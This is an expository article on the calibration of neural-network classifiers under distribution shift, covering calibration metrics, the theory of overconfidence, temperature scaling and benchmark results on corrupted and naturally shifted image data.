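# Calibration of classifiers under distribution shift, and constrained maximum-entropy training

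## What calibration is and how it is measured

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which attach a probability to each prediction. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predictions are right. If a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to each of a hundred predictions, about eighty of them are correct. Calibration matters when decisions depend on these probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should pass a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. How well this works depends on how reliably low confidence indicates a likely error.

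Calibration usually gets worse when the inputs stop resembling the training data, and confidence is typically too high. Several training losses are designed to prevent this by discouraging needlessly extreme probabilities. *MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) introduced one of them, the MaxEnt loss. Whether such a loss works depends a good deal on what one measures, and the usual measures have faults.

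### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into K positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the classes cat, dog and horse, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 0.67.

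This arithmetic does not guarantee that 0.67 is the probability that the photograph shows a cat. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) discourages the term "confidence" because the top score may be unrelated to the real probability of a correct answer. The term is still widely used.

Training adjusts the network so as to lower a loss, and the standard choice is cross-entropy. For one example with true class y, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that class:

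cross-entropy = −log p_y

With natural logarithms, the loss for the prediction above is 0.41 if the animal is a cat, 1.41 if it is a dog and 2.41 if it is a horse. The loss approaches zero only as the predicted probability of the true class approaches one.

Entropy has a similar name and a different job. It measures how spread out a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The cat prediction has an entropy of 0.83. The uniform prediction, one third for each class, has the largest possible entropy, log 3 or about 1.10, and a prediction that puts everything on one class has an entropy of zero. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that computing entropy does not require a label. A prediction can therefore have very low entropy and be wrong. For example, a prediction of 0.98 on "dog" and 0.01 on each of the other classes for a photograph of a cat has an entropy of 0.11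 and a cross-entropy of 4.6.

### Calibrated on which data?

Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. It is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower than its accuracy. The same classifier can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

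The definition applies to groups of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. It also depends on a particular joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a "calibrated classifier" is one that is calibrated on some distribution, usually the training distribution. Data from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD), a term that covers situations with little in common.

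Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays fixed (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*). For example, a hospital that starts to admit older patients sees a different mix of X-rays, but the chance of pneumonia given a particular X-ray stays the same.

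In label shift, conversely, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia predictor trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, followed by an outbreak. Pneumonia becomes more common, but infected lungs look the same as before. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. At a prevalence of 0.1%, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia. At a prevalence of 5%, the chance is 32%. A classifier that relied on this sign and was perfectly calibrated before the outbreak would still predict "healthy" for these patients with a confidence of 0.99, but would now be right only 68% of the time.

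The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes label shift as a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Real shifts need not be covariate shift or label shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives an example in which the chance of a disease at a given age changes while its overall frequency stays the same. If age is the input, this example is neither kind of shift.

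In all these cases the right answer is still one of the trained classes. Neo and colleagues separate such shifted inputs from inputs that belong to no trained class, like a photograph of a brick wall shown to the cat, dog and horse classifier. No classifier can be calibrated on these unrelated inputs, often called semantic OOD, because every prediction is wrong, so accuracy is zero, while the largest of K probabilities is at least 1/K. The best available output is the uniform one, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. Tests on unrelated inputs can show whether confidence drops when it should, but not whether a confidence of 0.7 on a blurred photograph of a cat means a 70% chance of being right.

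### Expected calibration error

The conditional probability in the definition is out of reach on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round this is to group them. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and compare the accuracy in each bin, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence in it, conf(Bₘ). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

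ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are correct. Forty have a confidence of 0.65, and 55% of them are correct. Then

ECE = 0.60 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.55 − 0.65| = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

Papers often multiply the result by 100 and would print it as 7 or 7%.

A reliability diagram plots the same quantities, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. The two points in the example, (0.95, 0.90) and (0.65, 0.55), are below the diagonal, so both groups of predictions are overconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, as Guo and colleagues mention, so readers cannot see that the larger gap in the example belongs to the smaller group. A histogram of the confidences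 next to the diagram shows these counts.

ECE checks only the probability of the predicted class. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, call this confidence calibration and contrast it with classwise calibration, which applies the same test to the probability of each class. A classifier can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a classifier labels 50 photographs "cat" and 50 "dog", always giving the predicted class a probability of 0.6 and the other class 0.4. If 40 of the cat predictions and 20 of the dog predictions are correct, accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so ECE is zero. But cats appear in 80% of the photographs given a cat probability of 0.6, and in 60% of those given a cat probability of 0.4.

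Classwise ECE detects this. For each class, it bins the predicted probabilities and takes the weighted average gap between them and the actual frequency of the class, then averages the results over the K classes. In the example it is 0.2. Because the predicted probabilities and the true frequencies each sum to one over the classes, the gaps for all K classes together cannot exceed 2, and classwise ECE cannot exceed 2/K. With 200 classes, even a very poor classifier scores at most 0.01, so a small classwise ECE on a dataset with many classes is weak evidence of good calibration.

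### How the bins affect the result

ECE depends on the number of bins chosen. Suppose 50 predictions have a confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.72, and another 50 have a confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.58. With ten bins, all 100 fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.10. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a short proof that, on the underlying distribution, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it.

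Narrow bins cause a different problem on a finite sample. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidences are all close to 0.8 and each prediction has its own bin, accuracy in every bin is either 1 or 0. The gap is then about 0.2 or 0.8, and ECE is about 0.32 even though the true calibration error is zero. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, the signal-to-noise ratio of a calibration test falls with the square root of the number of bins when the miscalibration is small, so four times as many bins require twice as many test examples. Valdenegro-Toro mentions the square root of the sample size as a rule of thumb for the number of bins, but adds that no single value is best. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they come from the same binning scheme and test sets of similar size.

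Gupta and colleagues measure calibration error without bins. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov error is based on a classical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They sort the predictions by confidence and keep two running totals, the sum of the confidences and the number of correct predictions, both divided by n. The error is the largest gap between the totals at any point. In the example with an ECE of 0.07, the totals differ by 0.04 after the less confident group and by 0.07 at the end, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error is also 0.07.

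Gupta and colleagues show that their measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, equals the exact, unbinned expected calibration error if the classifier is either overconfident or underconfident at every level. When the sign of the gap changes, the totals move apart and then back together, so the measure can be smaller than the average gap. For the groups at 0.62 and 0.68, it is 0.05, half the true average gap of 0.10. Neo and colleagues define the measure as an integral of the absolute gap, a form it takes only when the sign is constant.

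### Good calibration from a useless model

A more serious weakness is that all of these measures can be zero for a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose 70% of the photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, and a classifier always outputs 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. It predicts "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE, classwise ECE and Kolmogorov–Smirnov error are all zero. Kull and colleagues warn about this case, and *JUCAL* (2026) repeats the warning next to its own ECE results.

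*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that reporting accuracy alongside ECE is not enough to catch the trick. The paper's procedure keeps every predicted class but replaces every confidence with one number, the classifier's accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy stays the same and ECE drops to nearly zero, but the confidences no longer distinguish predictions that are likely to be correct from those that are not.

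The Brier score does expose the trick. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

It ranges from 0 (best) to 2. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, also divide by the number of classes, so values from different papers may be on different scales.

With two classes, a group of predictions with confidence c and accuracy a has an average Brier score of

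2(c − a)² + 2a(1 − a).

The first term is a penalty for miscalibration and vanishes when confidence equals accuracy. The second does not depend on the stated confidence at all. It is largest when the group is right half the time and shrinks as accuracy approaches one, which is why the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. It also rewards a classifier for keeping its reliable predictions apart from its doubtful ones. Kull and colleagues call the two parts calibration loss and refinement loss. Applied to the 100 predictions from before, now with two classes, the formula gives:

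| Confidence given to the two groups | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65, as the classifier had them | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.317 |
| 0.76 for every prediction | 0.76 | 0 | 0.365 |
| 0.90 and 0.55, each group's true accuracy | 0.76 | 0 | 0.306 |

By ECE and accuracy, the constant confidence is as good as the honest correction. By the Brier score it is worse than doing nothing.

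The same formula shows that the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that if a class has true probability a, the expected score is lowest only when the predicted probability c equals a. Cross-entropy is strictly proper too. But such scores mix calibration with how well the model fits. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) notes this about the Brier score, which a method can improve by classifying better while its confidences stay just as inflated. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score alongside a pure calibration measure. A claim of better calibration that rests on ECE and accuracy alone deserves some suspicion.

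### Label smoothing and temperature scaling

Two simple corrections serve as standard points of comparison for newer methods. Label smoothing acts during training. It moves a small part λ of each label's probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, write the new label as

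ỹ = (1 − λ)y + λ/K,

with λ typically between 0.01 and 0.1. For three classes and λ = 0.1, the label "cat" changes from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). Cross-entropy against this softer label is lowest at a confidence of 0.93, so the loss no longer favours ever larger logits. The focal loss, a different change to the training loss, instead gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well.

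Temperature scaling acts after training. It divides all the logits by a single positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above one flattens the probabilities, and a T below one sharpens them. With T = 2, the confidence of 0.67 in the cat example falls to 0.51. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a held-out validation set, and they assume that this set and the test data come from the same distribution. Under shift that assumption fails, and the T chosen on the old data may not suit the new data.

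## Mathematical reasons why confidence becomes too high on shifted inputs

Because calibration holds only relative to a distribution, a classifier can lose it without any change to the network.

### A change in the mix of inputs

Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to a large set of photographs. Of these, 80% are easy, and it labels 95% of them correctly. The other 20% are hard, and it gets 70% of them right. Its accuracy at this confidence is

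0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90,

so it is calibrated. Now the same classifier goes to work somewhere with worse light, where only 30% of the photographs with this confidence are easy:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775.

Confidence is still 0.9, which is now 0.125 too high. This is pure covariate shift. The whole excess comes from the new mix of photographs, and no individual photograph has become harder to classify.

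If 95% of the photographs were easy instead, accuracy would be 0.94 and the classifier would be underconfident. Confidence becomes too high when hard inputs become more common, which is what usually happens when a classifier is used outside the conditions it was trained in. Calibration depends on the mix because the classifier gives the same confidence to inputs that it has different chances of classifying correctly. If it gave 0.95 to the easy photographs and 0.70 to the hard ones, it would stay calibrated under any mix of the two.

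Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state exactly when accuracy at a given confidence survives a covariate shift. In the notation of the calibration definition, with X for the input, it stays the same at confidence p if and only if

E_old[P(Ŷ = Y | X) | P̂ = p] = E_new[P(Ŷ = Y | X) | P̂ = p].

Each side is the accuracy at confidence p. By the law of total probability, this accuracy is the average chance that the prediction is right, taken over the inputs that receive confidence p. Under covariate shift, the chance for each input stays fixed because neither the classifier nor p(y|x) changes, so only the weights in the average can differ. In the example, the left side is 0.90 and the right side is 0.775.

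The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of calibration, but it shows that a change in the input distribution need not damage calibration, contrary to a common assumption. Dong and colleagues give an example with a single numerical input x between −2 and 2. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1 − x²/4, while the true probability is 1 − |x|/2. The inputs at first cluster around −0.5 and later around +0.5. Both x = −1 and x = 1 receive a score of 0.75, and at both points the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes x = −1 rarer and x = 1 more common, but the classifier is exactly as overconfident as before. Dong and colleagues then use the theorem's condition to build a training loss, which requires unlabelled inputs from the new distribution.

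A classifier stays calibrated under every covariate shift only if its confidence on each input equals the true probability that its prediction for that input is correct. This is because a shift can put all the weight on a single input. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker property, since it only requires confidence to match accuracy on average over groups of inputs.

### Why cross-entropy keeps raising confidence

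Training adds an upward push of its own. As Guo and colleagues point out, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further by becoming more confident. With two classes, everything depends on the gap between the two logits:

| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
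| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 |

Doubling all the logits does not change any predicted class. If the model classifies every training example correctly, each doubling lowers the loss. The loss never reaches zero, so no finite logit size minimizes it.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens for linear classifiers whose classes a flat boundary can separate. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are approximately

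w(t) ≈ ŵ log t,

where ŵ points in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, and the weights grow without limit, though slowly: ten times as many steps always add about the same amount. If the final boundary misclassifies even one example in a held-out validation set, the validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to log t, because of the fourth column in the table.

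The same paper reports the pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training error fell from 4% to zero and the size of the weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the predicted probabilities got worse even as more predictions were correct.

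For deep networks, this has mostly been observed rather than proved. The proof covers only restricted cases, such as a network in which training changes a single layer and the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. Practitioners also stop training early or use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best, which fits the argument. People who tune for accuracy alone will therefore tend to use too little weight decay for good calibration.

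Training fits the size of the logits to data on which the network is almost always right. When noise or blur moves an image across the boundary between two classes, the large logits make the network confident in the wrong class.

### Far from the training data

The architecture can also make confidence too high. Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

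A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region the logits are z = Vx + a for a fixed matrix V and vector a. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray. The ray cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. From there on, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. If one class has a strictly larger vₖ · x than the others, the gap between the two largest logits eventually grows linearly with α, so the softmax confidence approaches one.

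Suppose the logit gap in a two-class problem is 0.2α. Confidence is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. With a temperature of 2, confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at α = 100. The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

A much stronger assumption is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as the paper acknowledges. However, its experiments suggest that overconfidence persists within the valid range. The researchers multiplied each random noise image by the smallest α that produced a confidence of 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still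 received a confidence above 95%. These images are unrelated to the training data, though, and very different from a shifted input such as a photograph taken in fog.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, the logits depend on the input's closeness to stored training points. Far from all of these points, every logit approaches zero and the prediction approaches uniform. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) fixes the problem in ordinary networks by adding an extra class, and proves that this class comes to dominate the original classes far from the data.

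### Evidence that outputs drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For cross-entropy, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training set, so with ten equally common classes the outputs move towards 0.1 each and confidence falls.

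The experiments covered eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects and product reviews. The size of the shift was estimated by how well a separate small model could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Predictions were closer to the constant when the estimated shift was larger.

In the proposed mechanism, a trained layer responds strongly to the few directions that training inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs line up with these directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In the trained networks, the biases alone gave nearly the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues measured both the shrinking signal and the effect of the biases in several networks. Their theorems cover a simpler case, with two classes, inputs of length at most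 one and no biases except in the last layer. The theorem on shrinking outputs also assumes that the signal misses a narrow set of directions, and only experiments can show whether this holds for real shifted inputs.

The two results are compatible because they describe different ways inputs can move away from the training data. Hein and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and let its size grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues keep its size bounded and let its direction change. Even in Kang and colleagues' simplified network, which has no biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the effect Hein and colleagues describe returns once inputs can grow.

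The drift also has exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause mistakes, produced stronger signals than normal digits and moved predictions away from the constant. One type of pixel noise did the same in a network that estimates age from faces, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles. The product-review result is weaker evidence than the others because it includes only shifted examples that the model misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about their mistakes on any data.

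A classifier can become less confident under shift and still be overconfident. If a shift reduces accuracy from 0.95 to 0.60 and confidence from 0.95 to 0.80, the predictions have moved towards the constant, but the classifier is overconfident by 0.20. Kang and colleagues measured the distance to the constant, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. In tests by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, where the best possible value is 0.1.

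### Why a temperature fitted on clean data is not enough

A small example shows how far off a temperature can be. Let each input be a single number, 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Cats and dogs are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the correct logit gap as

2x/σ².

A classifier that learns this rule at σ = 1 uses a gap of 2x. It is perfectly calibrated, with accuracy and average confidence both at 0.84, and temperature scaling on clean data returns T = 1. If the noise doubles, the correct gap becomes x/2, so the classifier needs T = 4. If the noise triples, it needs T = 9. Clean data alone cannot be used to determine which temperature will be right. With T left at 1 and the noise doubled, accuracy drops to 0.69 while average confidence rises to 0.88, because the noise pushes many inputs further from the boundary at zero.

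In this example, some temperature is always right, but it is hard to find. For the mixture of easy and hard photographs, no temperature is fully right. With two classes, a temperature of about 1.8 lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.775, which calibrates the classifier on the new mix but would make it underconfident on the old one. Changing the temperature also cannot separate the easy photographs from the hard ones, since two inputs with the same logits receive the same confidence at every temperature.

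In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) found this problem on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. When they fitted one temperature to all the images, the measured calibration error was far lower on the pooled images than on individual corruptions. Their method fits a temperature to each corruption and then learns to predict a suitable temperature from the network's internal features. On unseen batches of cell images, it reduced the average ECE from 13.8% to 5.3%. But it requires labelled data from several domains, and they expect it to work only when a new domain resembles the known ones.

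Temperature scaling can fail even without a shift. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) considers K classes that overlap in pairs, so that in an overlap each of two classes has a probability of one half. The networks it studies are nearly certain about every training example and treat all the other classes as about equally unlikely. Raising the temperature takes probability from the favoured class but spreads it over all K − 1 others, when it should go only to the class that overlaps with it. The paper proves that with many classes and substantial overlap, the scaled probabilities are no better than a random guess, even if the best possible temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

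### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

No useful method can guarantee calibrated confidences on every new distribution, even with unlimited labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. Suppose a method outputs a predicted class and a confidence for each new input. Without labels for these inputs, the data are consistent with every prediction being correct, which gives an accuracy of 1, and with every prediction being wrong, which gives an accuracy of 0. The method outputs the same confidences in both cases, so they must be wrong in at least one. The only exception is a method that guesses at random and gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. It is calibrated on every distribution, but its predictions are useless because they ignore the input.

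The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a new distribution if and only if the available data and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x). This result carries over to calibration because a calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. Average confidence can be computed without labels, so a general guarantee of calibration would also provide a way to measure accuracy without labels.

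Garg and colleagues also show that knowing the shift is either covariate shift or label shift is not enough to determine the right confidence from unlabelled inputs. In the earlier pneumonia example, about 10% of X-rays show the shadow typical of pneumonia before the outbreak. One month the share rises to 14%. If this is label shift, 5% of patients are now ill instead of 0.1%, and the chance of pneumonia given the shadow has risen to 32%. If it is covariate shift, that chance is still 0.9%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, but for an X-ray with the shadow, the right confidence in "healthy" is 0.68 under label shift and 0.99 under covariate shift.

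Correcting the probabilities becomes possible once we assume a particular kind of shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that under label shift, the correction follows from Bayes' rule: each class probability is multiplied by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For the patient with the shadow, the factors are 50 for pneumonia and 0.95 for healthy, which raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.9% to 32%. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses estimates of the same ratios to measure miscalibration on unlabelled data.

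For covariate shift, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, multiply the logits for each input by p_old(x)/p_new(x). An input four times as common in the new data as in the old effectively receives a temperature of 4. Estimating the ratio requires unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. The covariate shift assumption, that p(y|x) stays the same, determines the right answer only where the old data contain similar inputs. It is little help for a kind of image that never occurred in training, because p(y|x) was never observed for such images.

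A loss computed only from the training set, such as the MaxEnt loss, uses less information than any of these corrections. It can lower confidence in advance, but the training set alone is not enough to determine how much a particular shift requires. If the new inputs are easier than the training inputs, lower confidence makes calibration worse.

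## Measured calibration on corrupted and naturally shifted data

In theory, a distribution shift can make a classifier's confidence too high, make it too low, or leave it well calibrated. To find out which usually happens, researchers need labeled data that differs from the training data. They get it by corrupting ordinary test images or by collecting data from new places and times.

### Corrupted images

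The most widely used corrupted test sets come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. Each type has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. There are also four extra corruption types, so some studies report results for 16 or 19 types.

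The photographs and labels are the same at every severity, so any change in accuracy or confidence must come from the corruption. Researchers can see how calibration changes as the corruption gets more severe. But severity levels are not comparable across types of corruption. Fog often hides an object that a change in brightness leaves visible, so severity 3 can be mild for one corruption and serious for another.

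Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions but allow other distortions, such as uniform noise. A network can therefore be trained on something close to a test corruption, which makes the shift smaller than it looks.

Corrupted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet are still standard test sets. *TrustMix* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for pretrained models, uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images corrupted at severity 5, the highest level, as its shifted data. Results at that level alone give little idea of calibration under milder corruption, such as slight blur.

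### New hospitals, cameras and years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue from some hospitals and is tested on tissue from another. In a second, a model identifies animals in photographs from camera traps not used in training. A third has satellite images from before 2013 for training and from 2016 or later for testing, and the score is the model's accuracy in the world region where it does worst.

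Accuracy on tumours falls from 93.2% to 70.3%, and worst-region accuracy on the satellite images falls from 48.6% to 32.3%. The causes of these large drops are hard to identify because several things change at once. For example, images from a new camera trap have different light and vegetation and a different mix of animals, so covariate shift and label shift occur together.

Some of the drop may also come from the new data being harder, rather than from the shift itself. Dense wheat, for example, is harder to count even for a model trained on it. To account for this, Koh and colleagues trained comparison models on a mixture of old and new data where they could. The 48.6% for satellite images comes from such a model, but the 93.2% for tumours was measured on slides from the training hospitals, which may be easier.

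WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts reduce performance, because it only includes datasets where the shift caused a large drop. Koh and colleagues tested other shifts, including driving scenes from other locations and product reviews from other years, but left them out because they caused no appreciable drop.

The standard WILDS scores measure accuracy and similar quantities, not calibration. Many studies of calibration under natural shift instead use new versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs selected because a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, misclassifies them. When accuracy is close to zero, ECE is close to average confidence, so networks similar to the ResNet-50 are bound to look badly calibrated on ImageNet-A, which affects any comparison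 with other models.

### What the 2019 benchmark found

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. For images, they trained residual networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet data and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities. They compared ordinary networks with several alternatives:

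- temperature scaling, fitted on clean validation images
- ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points
- dropout, which averages many predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units
- approximate Bayesian methods, which treat some or all of the weights as uncertain.

On mildly corrupted images, all the methods had similarly low ECE. As severity rose, both accuracy and calibration got worse for every method. The ECE of temperature scaling increased sharply, while ensembles held up best. The paper's tables pool all severities and give quartiles over the corrupted test sets:

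| Training data and method | Lower quartile of ECE | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

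On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered the median ECE by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%, so it helped on the harder sets too, but less. ECE was still above 0.18 on a quarter of the corrupted sets, so a temperature fitted on clean images did not keep the network calibrated. Later papers often cite this study as evidence that temperature scaling fails under shift, which slightly overstates the image results.

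Temperature scaling worsened calibration on a dataset of online advertisements, where the task is to predict whether a user will click. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some of the categories that describe each advertisement with random ones. The median ECE was 0.097 for the ordinary network and 0.113 after temperature scaling. Ensembles had a median ECE of 0.100, no better than the ordinary network, but they had the best Brier score at most levels of shift.

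Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's advantage on images comes from having ten times as many weights as a single network. They doubled the number of filters in a single network, and its calibration under medium and strong shift did not improve. Five networks were enough for most of the ensemble's gain.

Ovadia and colleagues also trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts from ten others. They call these posts shifted, but the posts belong to none of the topics the classifier was trained on, so the experiment does not test calibration.

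### Newer models on ImageNet

Two years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reported more encouraging results for images, based on 180 models from 16 families. Vision Transformers (ViT), which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly on ImageNet-C than that of most other families. Under strong corruption, larger models tended to be better calibrated than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern on clean images. Accuracy usually fell much more than ECE rose.

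Minderer and colleagues concluded that accuracy and calibration could improve together. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that this was no longer true on clean ImageNet images. They compared three designs from around 2022 that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer). ConvNeXt was more accurate than the ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038).

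The newer models had larger errors because they were underconfident. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and ECE, but binning is unlikely to explain a difference this size. Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with about 3,000 images in each and got the same pattern with 25 and 50 bins.

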